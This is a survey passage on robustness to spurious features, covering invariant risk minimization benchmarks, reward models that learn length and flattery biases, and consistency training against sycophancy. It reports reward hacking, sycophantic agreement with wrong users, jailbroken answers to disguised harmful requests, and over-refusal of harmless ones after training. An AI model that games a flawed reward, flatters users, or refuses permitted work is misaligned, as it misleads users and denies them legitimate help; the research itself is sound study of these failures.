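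No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. With a modern network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, ordinary training exceeded the best published results on the four datasets they checked. Their Colored MNIST figures are averages over three choices of test environment, so they aren't comparable with the original 66.9%. But IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when they used the test environment to choose the settings, which designers can't do for situations they haven't foreseen.

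A later version of DomainBed covered 14 methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) reached similar conclusions in medicine. It compared eight methods on intensive-care records from US hospitals and on chest X-rays from four sites. It scored each model by the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays from a hospital outside the United States, ordinary training scored 0.862 and IRM 0.857, while a model trained at that hospital scored 0.894. Performance therefore dropped when models moved to a new hospital, and IRM did not reduce the drop.

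The task on the intensive-care records was to predict which patients would die in hospital. A model trained in the ordinary way on other regions scored 0.879 in the South, slightly higher than a model trained on Southern patients (0.852), so the South was not really out of distribution. Accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues strengthened the invariance penalties, because the penalties made the models discard useful information when there was no real shift to protect against.

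Zhang and colleagues then added a copy of the outcome to the records as an artificial shortcut. The copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% at test. Ordinary training scored 0.305 and IRM 0.347, both much worse than guessing. When they instead chose the settings on a separate group of patients for whom the copy was wrong half the time, the scores rose to 0.678 and 0.733. IRM helped a little against this extreme shortcut, but data from an intermediate environment helped much more.

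### Whether the benchmarks were a fair test

IRM is meant for cases where a correlation in the training data becomes misleading at test. If a benchmark contains no such change, giving up useful correlations can only lower accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are usually more accurate on the test distribution too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If shortcuts did serious harm, some of the models that gained the most from them in training should do worse at test.

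The same pattern can also come from averaging. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of related examples where the pattern reverses, so that higher accuracy on the training distribution goes with lower accuracy at test. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained over half of the test set.

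This criticism weakens the case against IRM but doesn't show that IRM works. DomainBed also included Colored MNIST, which was designed to contain the harmful change, and IRM had no real advantage there without test data. Better evidence comes from a study of text classifiers in which the researchers controlled how the shortcut varied.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film plots, and created shortcuts in three ways. In one, they inserted words that matched the correct label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on film plots with inserted words, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data like the training data, IRM was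 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training.

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in a collection of online biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%. For the hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still worse than guessing.

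The benefit was smaller when the shortcut carried some meaning of its own. In film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues linked Morgan Freeman's name to positive reviews and Adam Sandler's to negative ones. With a large λ, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to large models and agents. The researchers trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which gives training little freedom to produce a network that is invariant only near its training data. They also had to know the shortcut to build environments in which it varied. A designer who knows the shortcut has other options, such as balancing the data or using GroupDRO. When Zhou and colleagues ran tests on Waterbirds with a strong shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 68%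 for ordinary training, 74% for IRM and 79% for GroupDRO.

IRM may be most useful when designers have data sources that differ in the right way but don't know what the shortcut is, though the evidence for that case is weaker. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study of logical inference between sentences, in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and more when the researchers built them around a known bias.

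### When a spurious feature is worth using

A further objection is that a model can be right to use a spurious feature. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, consider an outcome Y with two causes, only one of which the model can observe:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The causes and the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The model receives C₂ and X as input, but not C₁. X does not cause Y, so a purely causal predictor uses only C₂ and has an average squared error of 2. But X contains information about the hidden cause C₁, since X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise. The best predictor that uses both inputs is 1.5·C₂ + 0.5·X, with an error of 1.5.

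If the average of C₁ rises by 2 after the model has learned these weights, the causal predictor's error rises to 6, because it has no information about the change. The predictor that also uses X follows part of the change, and its error is only 2.5. If X instead gains extra noise with variance v, the second predictor's error is 1.5 + v/4, which is worse than the causal predictor's once v exceeds 2. So whether to use X depends on which change occurs.

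Zuo and Wang propose deciding this separately for each new environment. Their method uses signs that don't require labels, such as an unusually large variance in X, to choose which features the model should rely on. It improved predictions in simulations and two applications, although the gain was small in the one that predicted income from census data. It works only if some training environments disrupt the spurious feature, because the method has to learn from them what the disruption looks like.

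CoinRun has the same structure. The coin is usually out of view at the start of a level, so if it is at the right-hand end in 90% of levels, an agent that ignored this correlation would waste time. The designers want the agent to use the correlation until the coin comes into view and then go for the coin, which is a more complicated requirement than ignoring position.

### Proxies that are perfect in training

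IRM can't help when a proxy predicts reward perfectly in training, as the wall did in the original CoinRun levels. Whether designers sort those levels into environments by background, difficulty or anything else, a critic that predicts 10 points for reaching the wall has zero error in all of them. No rescaling would improve it, so its penalty is zero for any λ. A critic that predicts 10 points for reaching the coin does equally well, so the objective doesn't distinguish between them. If the coin is sometimes harder to recognise than the wall, the objective favours the wall.

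*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes this as a perfect spurious correlation, in which some combinations of feature and label never occur in training. IRM also fails when an imperfect proxy is equally strongly correlated with the goal in every environment. Zhou and colleagues prove for their linear model that if the spurious correlations are identical in all environments, no amount of data reveals which features are invariant. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM turns into ordinary training when the shortcut is equally strong in both environments.

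The designers therefore still need some levels where the coin is away from the wall, and ordinary training benefits from those levels too. It is an open question whether IRM would let an agent learn the intended goal from fewer of them.

IRM infers what is irrelevant from differences between training environments, so it can't identify a proxy as irrelevant if the proxy works perfectly in all of them. A built-in symmetry such as quarter-turn equivariance doesn't have this limitation, because it adds information that the training data lack.

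## Reward models made indifferent to irrelevant features

In CoinRun, a program computes the reward, but nobody can write a program that scores how helpful an answer is. Developers of language models therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. A reward model can learn a proxy much as the CoinRun agent did, so researchers have tried to make reward models ignore features such as an answer's length.

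### Learning a reward from comparisons

People read a prompt x and two answers, and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(x, y), and developers usually assume that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). If two answers score 2 and 1, the first should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer people chose and y_l the one they rejected.

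Features other than quality also predict which answers people choose. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. In one study it cites, a language model that followed a rule to prefer longer answers matched 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. People also tend to choose answers that agree with them, and reward models give higher scores to answers that state more confidence.

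The language model is now the policy, and reinforcement learning maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π_ref. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose a flattering opening adds 0.5 to any answer's score. Between two otherwise equal answers, the reward model then predicts that people choose the flattering one only 62% of the time. But with β = 0.1, the extra 0.5 multiplies the odds of a flattering opening by e⁵, or about 148. A model that used to flatter in 5% of its answers would now do so in 89%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same sequence for agreement with the user: the reward model picks up the association from the data, and the policy amplifies it.

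### A wrong goal or a wrong reward

The reward model's error resembles goal misgeneralization. Length and quality both predict the labels, and the model learns a proxy for quality that depends partly on length.

The policy, however, now has a wrong training signal. Unlike the CoinRun agent, a policy that pads its answers earns a high reward for its mistake. This is reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats "goal misgeneralization" as another name for it, but a better reward helps only against reward hacking, not against goal misgeneralization.

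Sometimes the labels are wrong too. If people choose flattering answers over accurate ones, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly still rewards flattery, and more labels of the same kind won't fix this.

### Counterfactual invariance and the independence penalty

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, state what it would mean for a reward model to ignore an attribute. Let Z be the attribute, such as length, and let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had had the value z. The reward model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

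r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

Counterfactual invariance is the same kind of condition as invariance to rotation, but while a program can rotate a maze, no formula can cut a 100-word answer to 50 words and change nothing else about it. Wang and colleagues therefore enforce a weaker condition that they can check without pairs of answers that differ only in length. They require the score to be statistically independent of Z, here length, so that long and short answers have the same distribution of scores. In the causal diagram they assume, every counterfactually invariant score meets this condition.

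Independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose a reward model adds a point for length on coding prompts and subtracts one on history prompts. If the two kinds are equally common and otherwise alike, long and short answers can have the same overall distribution of scores, yet lengthening any single answer changes its score.

Lamparth and colleagues retested a correction that subtracts the part of each reward score that the answer's length predicts. Across five reward models, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average correlation rose to 0.116. The second figure matters more because a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt.

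To apply their penalty, Wang and colleagues sort the training answers into bins by length, or by whatever attribute they want the model to ignore. They then minimize

preference loss + λ · Σ_{m,m′} MMD(P_m, P_m′)

where P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are, including differences in spread and shape as well as in average. A "conditional" version of the penalty compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected ones only with rejected ones.

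In their test for flattery, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen answer in 80% of training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They used the resulting reward models to train Llama-3 8B policies and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

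The two versions may differ because only the unconditional penalty works against an accurate score. Of the answers with the phrase, 80% were chosen, so an accurate score has to be higher on average for answers with the phrase than for those without. However, the experiment is a narrow test of flattery. The user's guess in these prompts was correct, so dropping the phrase does not make a policy more truthful.

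The conditional version was not always better. Wang and colleagues also trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food. On reviews that mentioned the topic, average accuracy was as follows:

| Reward model | Yelp reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 74% |
| Unconditional penalty | 98% | 88% |
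| Conditional penalty | 99% | 58% |

Lamparth and colleagues note that the low IMDB figure could come from a failed training run. Even so, a designer could not have known in advance which version to use.

### Pairs that count as ties

Wang and colleagues have to name each attribute they want the model to ignore. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead start from what should matter. Their method, Crome, is a form of data augmentation for preference pairs:

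1. A large language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse. Each original and its rewrite form a new pair, with the better version labelled as preferred.
3. The researchers place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer is any use there, so whatever separates them should not affect the score.
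4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues also made ties that come closer to a counterfactual pair, by having the language model rewrite the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one but keep its original style. These ties gave the best results on reWordBench, which tests whether reward models still rank answers correctly after changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing. Ties made by moving two answers to an unrelated question gave the best results on RewardBench, a general test of how often a reward model prefers the better answer. This method leaves the text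 of the answers unchanged, whereas a rewrite may accidentally change the content.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome scored 87.84% on RewardBench, compared with 81.22% for ordinary training and 82.54% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. The gain over RRM came mostly from the safety and reasoning questions. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, generated the lists and rewrites, Crome scored 85.15%, so part of the gain depends on which model is used to identify the relevant features.

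The 2025 paper tested the effect on answers only by Best-of-N selection, in which an unchanged policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With N = 32, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's pick in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's pick in 21.9%. Lamparth and colleagues report a later experiment that trained policies. After a correction for length, the policy trained with Crome won 59.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and the policy trained with an ordinary reward model won 52.4%.

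### Splitting the representation

Two methods from 2026 are designed to separate relevant from irrelevant information inside the model. In CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues, an encoder splits the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. The score depends only on the causal part, and a penalty keeps that part as small as possible. A second network learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. A decoder must rebuild the original summary from both parts together, so the encoder can't discard information.

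Yang and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of solutions to math problems and then used each reward model to train a policy. The starting model solved 66.9% of the test problems.

| Reward model | Ranks the test pairs correctly | Problems solved by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM, which learns goal-related features | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM, which compresses its representation | 66.1% | 48.0% |
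| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

CausalRM improved the policy, but the InfoRM result shows that ranking accuracy can be a poor predictor of policy performance. InfoRM ranked pairs almost as well as the ordinary reward model, yet its policy's solve rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

CausalRM was also less affected by an artificial shortcut than an ordinary reward model. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset, then tested both models on pairs where the phrase appeared at random. Compared with training on clean data, ranking accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary model and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

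The training objective doesn't make clear why this should work. The encoder has to put whatever predicts people's choices into the causal part, which determines the score, and remove it from the other part. A stock phrase that predicts those choices would therefore go into the causal part. The pressure to keep that part small may push out weaker clues, but nothing in the objective distinguishes a spurious predictor from a real one. As with invariant risk minimization, a proxy that fitted the labels perfectly would satisfy the objective.

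Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, add outside information about relevance. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer alone. Each training prompt has four answers by different writers or models, so the decoder should learn to rely on what the answers share and not on their individual styles. The reconstruction error s is small when the answer fits the prompt. The reward model then minimizes the average of

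−log σ((r_w − r_l) + k·(s_w − s_l))

where w and l mark the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer fits the prompt better, the second term is negative, and the reward model has to widen the gap between the scores to compensate.

With Gemma-2-9B, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for RRM. Lu and colleagues did not train a policy on the reward. When they used the reward model to pick the best of eight answers, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 48.31% to 49.94%.

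Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.73% to 88.24%. The method can penalize good answers to harmful requests, because these are often refusals, which fit the prompt badly. Lu and colleagues turned the extra term off for the most extreme 7% of training pairs, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### The order of answer options

None of these methods guarantees invariance, because none can change an irrelevant attribute and leave everything else exactly as it was. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is an exception, because a program can list every order and the correct option stays the same. These reorderings form a symmetry group. The same symmetry matters when a language model judges two answers, since such judges often favour the answer in one position.

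*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) builds this invariance into existing language models. A language model gets word order from a position number for each token (a word or piece of a word) and from a mask that lets each token draw information only from earlier ones. Set-LLM replaces both. All options start from the same position number, so the words within an option have an order but the options do not. A new mask stops the tokens of one option from drawing on those of another. Without this mask, the model couldn't tell "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great" when the two statements are items in a set, because the swapped words have the same position numbers.

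Set-LLM provably gives the same output for every order of the answer options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, an ordinary Gemma 2B model trained on the task averaged 55.2% over all orders but chose correctly in every order for only 23.7% of questions. Set-LLM scored 57.8% on both measures. A majority vote of the ordinary model over all orders is also invariant and scored 58.9%, but it takes 24 runs for a question with four options. Across five base models and four datasets, Set-LLM with some additional training beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 cases.

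This symmetry would rule out the proxy that Mishra and colleagues produced by always putting the correct answer at option A. Without the letters, no option is first, so the model can't learn to choose the first one, though it could still learn to choose the longest.

### Attributes entangled with quality

Making a reward model indifferent to length is harder than making it indifferent to order, because an answer may be longer for a good reason. Suppose an answer explains all five steps of a repair and is then cut to half its length. If the cut removed only padding, the score should stay the same, but if it removed some of the steps, the score should fall.

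Lamparth and colleagues report that when Bu and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data, the reward model's failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The policy trained on it wrote 125 tokens on average, down from 198 for its starting model, and lost to a policy trained on the ordinary reward by 45% to 25%, with the rest ties. Bu and colleagues did better with a reward model that learns how much length should count for each prompt. The policy trained on it beat the ordinary one by 37% to 28% and still wrote shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that strong length correction had reversed the bias and reduced correctness in some recent reward models.

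Irrelevant attributes are also entangled with one another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the reward

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

As the length penalty λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. This is probably because reward models favour confidence and expressing doubt takes words, so the penalty gave the policy a second reason to drop its caveats. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have concluded that the penalty worked. Similarly, removing one shortcut made image classifiers rely more on another.

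Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test of a reward model on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect this, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The best policy depends on the starting model π_ref as well as on the reward, and the fixed answers need not reflect what the starting model usually writes. In their proof, the same corrected reward gets the same test results in four cases that differ only in the starting model. In the first case, the correction succeeds. In the second, it succeeds but shifts the policy towards another bias. In the third, it causes such a shift without any benefit, and in the fourth, it lowers true quality without causing a shift.

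To tell whether a correction has removed a bias or shifted it to another feature, developers have to optimize a policy against the reward and measure what the policy does. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two different models and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 published corrections, including those of Wang and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues, and none came with enough of this evidence to show that it had removed the bias. Even the full test would miss a shift towards a feature that nobody measured.

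## Language models trained to ignore irrelevant cues

Developers can try to stop a language model from flattering its users by correcting the reward model, or by training the language model itself to ignore parts of a prompt that shouldn't affect its answer. The second approach is usually aimed at sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

Suppose a clean prompt asks for the product of −8 and −4 and offers four options: (A) −4, (B) 4, (C) 32 and (D) −32. A cued prompt adds "I think the answer is B" at the start. A sycophantic model may answer C to the clean prompt and B to the cued one. Consistency training teaches it to respond to the cued prompt as it would to the clean one. This is data augmentation in which the transformation adds a cue and the label is the model's own answer to the clean prompt, so nobody has to supply the correct answer.

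### Matching answers or activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the model's output. Developers first record the model's answer y to each clean prompt. They then train the model to give that answer to the cued prompt, by minimizing

−log p(y | cued prompt)

If the model gives C a probability of 20% on the cued prompt, the loss is 1.61. At 90% it is 0.11.

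At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, developed a version that works inside the network. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimizes the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

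‖h_{t,l}(cued prompt; θ) − h_{t,l}(clean prompt; θ₀)‖²

Here h stands for the activations, θ for the weights being trained and θ₀ for the weights before training, so the target stays fixed. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, which in the example is the question and its options. Training on every position had led to divergent behaviour.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into the model while it processed the cued prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying the activations of a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so the cue seems to affect the answer through many layers.

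They then trained five models on questions where the user preferred a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user.

| Model | Avoids the wrong suggestion: before, BCT, ACT | Accuracy on clean questions: before, BCT, ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.7%, 64.0% | 61.0%, 61.6%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 80.0%, 82.4% | 76.9%, 78.7%, 77.7% |
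| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 74.0%, 73.3% | 65.9%, 66.0%, 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 79.5%, 80.1% | 81.4%, 82.3%, 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 89.2%, 86.7% | 90.3%, 89.1%, 87.8% |

Both methods improved every Gemma model by roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, had less room to improve. BCT improved it by about 3 points, ACT's gain was within the margin of error, and both methods slightly reduced its accuracy.

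The same methods can teach a model to refuse disguised harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. On one test, BCT reduced the share of disguised harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked suspicious. On one set of these, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% after BCT and to 95.2% after ACT. Every training target was a refusal, and the researchers expect that mixing in harmless requests would make the model refuse fewer of them.

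### Correct cues lose their influence too

A user who says "I think the answer is B" is sometimes right. Irpan and colleagues warned that their models might learn to ignore too much, but they tested only wrong suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin also tested correct ones in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. About 80% of the training cues named a wrong answer.

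Two of the methods were BCT and ACT. A third, AttCT, matches the model's attention, which is how much each token draws on the others. The fourth, RMCT, uses reinforcement learning. It samples many answers and compares p̂, the rate at which the model gives the cued letter, with p_ref, the rate without the cue. Each sampled answer then earns

r = −(p̂ − p_ref)(y − p̂)

where y is 1 if the answer is the cued letter and 0 if it isn't. If the model answers B 70% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, B earns −0.15 and any other answer earns +0.35. Once the two rates match, every answer earns zero.

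Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true. The table shows how often a wrong cue made a model switch to the cued answer on questions it had answered correctly without a cue. The "other cues" are five types that did not appear in training, such as a planted earlier answer.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
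|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method worked on the cue it trained on, but most worked much less well on other cues. RMCT's result on Gemma looks better than it is, because that model answered D to 54% of questions without cues, so it resisted cues for other letters partly because it favored D. Some of BCT's effect on Gemma also had little to do with cues, since training the model on its own answers to prompts without cues achieved about two-thirds of BCT's reduction in cue following. On Llama, the same control increased cue following.

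To compare correct and wrong cues fairly, the researchers used questions that a model got wrong without a cue both before and after training. They added a cue that named either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, Gemma followed the correct cue on 62% of these questions and the wrong cue on 57%. After BCT, it followed the correct cue on 6% and the wrong cue on 5%. Llama followed the correct cue on 58% and the wrong cue on 56% before training, and each on 5% after RMCT.

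A larger test used six wordings of the cue in four positions. The researchers would have called a method selective if the drop in following correct cues, in percentage points, was at most 0.5 times the drop in following wrong cues. On Gemma, this ratio ranged from 1.10 to 1.32 across methods. For BCT it was 1.26, with drops of 38.4 points for correct cues and 30.4 for wrong ones. On Llama, the ratio was 1.24 to 1.36 for three of the methods. It was 3.55 for BCT, but only because BCT barely reduced the following of wrong cues when the researchers pooled all four positions.

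A ratio above 1 slightly exaggerates the harm, because the models followed correct cues more often before training and that rate had further to fall. As proportions of the original rates, the drops on Gemma were about equal, with ratios from 0.87 to 1.06. The untrained model also followed correct cues only slightly more often than wrong ones (62% versus 57%). It therefore had little ability to distinguish them before consistency training, and the training did not create that ability.

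### Why the objective has this effect

BCT fixes the target before anyone adds the cue. For a given question, the cue therefore carries no information about the target, and the loss is lowest when

p(answer | question, cue) = p₀(answer | question) for every cue

where p₀ gives the original model's probabilities on the clean prompt. Suppose the model wrongly answers D to the multiplication and the user says "I think the answer is C". BCT then trains the model to answer D. Cases like this were common. The cue named the correct answer in 239 of the training questions, and the target disagreed with it in 144 of them for Gemma and 114 for Llama. The other three methods use different targets, but ignoring the cue minimizes their objectives too.

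The product of −8 and −4 doesn't depend on what the user thinks, so invariance to the user's opinion looks like the right requirement for a model that knows the answer. If the model doesn't know the answer, the opinion may be useful evidence, much as the coin's usual position is useful to a CoinRun agent that can't yet see the coin. The model's best guess therefore need not have the same invariance as the correct answer.

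Gupta and colleagues tried to repair BCT by changing its targets. One variant treats the cue as a witness who is right 80% of the time, and samples the target with probabilities proportional to

p₀(answer | question) · L(answer)

where L is 0.8 for the cued option and the remaining 0.2 is split equally among the others. With four options, an answer that the model had given a probability of 25% rises to 80% when the cue names it, while one it had given 2% rises only to about 20%. The other variant uses the answer key. It keeps targets that are right, corrects a wrong target if the cue is right, and drops the remaining examples.

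Neither variant made the models selective. On Gemma, both variants weakened the effect on both correct and wrong cues, with ratios of 1.45 and 1.06. Rewarding correct answers instead of consistent ones may work better. Qian Wang and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, did this using reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time, and their models kept their performance when the cue was right.

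### Where the cue sits and how it reaches the answer

In training, the cue always came before the question. The researchers then moved it to three other places and measured how much each method reduced the original model's tendency to follow wrong cues.

| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
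| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Negative numbers mean that the trained model followed wrong cues more than the original did. Late cues are stronger on average, but that doesn't explain the pattern, because among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT still reduced cue-following by 82% for cues before the options and 17% for cues after them. Only RMCT on Llama largely avoided the problem. On Gemma, RMCT's last two figures fell to 18% and 10% under a stricter count that allowed for the preference for D.

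The cue's position may matter so much because a token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens. When the cue comes first, it can affect how the model processes the question and the options, and ACT and AttCT train the model to prevent this. When the cue comes after the options, it can't affect that processing, which makes much of the training irrelevant.

Training BCT with cues in all four positions raised the share of the effect it removed at the end of the prompt from 18% to 93% on Gemma and from −21% to 55% on Llama. On Llama it also halved the effect at the front. It did not make either model selective. As with rotated digits, the models learned an invariance mostly where the training examples covered it.

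In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues had identified a circuit that carries a cue to the answer through a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. To test whether the errors that remained after consistency training still came from this circuit, they reset its heads to the values they have on the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, depending on the model and method, compared with 82% in the original Gemma and 65% in the original Llama. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

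The circuit therefore stayed in use. To find out what had changed, they copied the trained attention weights into the original model one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, and copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These two methods seem to work largely by reducing what reaches the circuit. RMCT also changes other weights, so this test could not locate its effect.

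### Models that are already sycophantic

Consistency training relies on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. To test models that don't, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave open models one of four faults, then applied BCT, ACT and five other consistency methods.

One experiment created sycophancy by training models on problems where a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The user was always right in training, so "confirm the answer if it is correct" and "confirm the answer" fitted the data equally well, as did reaching the coin and reaching the wall in CoinRun. At test time the user was wrong, for example proposing 8 instead of 6 for 48 and 18, and the models often confirmed the answer anyway.

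ACT then raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and BCT raised it by 10.0. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs with ACT and in 7 of 20 with BCT, so the evidence that BCT makes sycophancy worse is weak. ACT cut reward hacking, another of the induced faults, by 55.2 points, and BCT cut it by 48.5.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and DeepMind's to the model's behaviour before training. A model that is already sycophantic often gives sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, and those answers then serve as training targets. They also suggest that consistency training strengthens whatever behaviour is stable. Their sycophantic models followed a rigid template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. On the same prompts, the outputs of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking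 as for sycophancy.

The harm may be limited in practice. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions. Researchers also created these faults artificially, and faults that arise naturally may respond differently. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before applying consistency training, and retesting the model afterwards.

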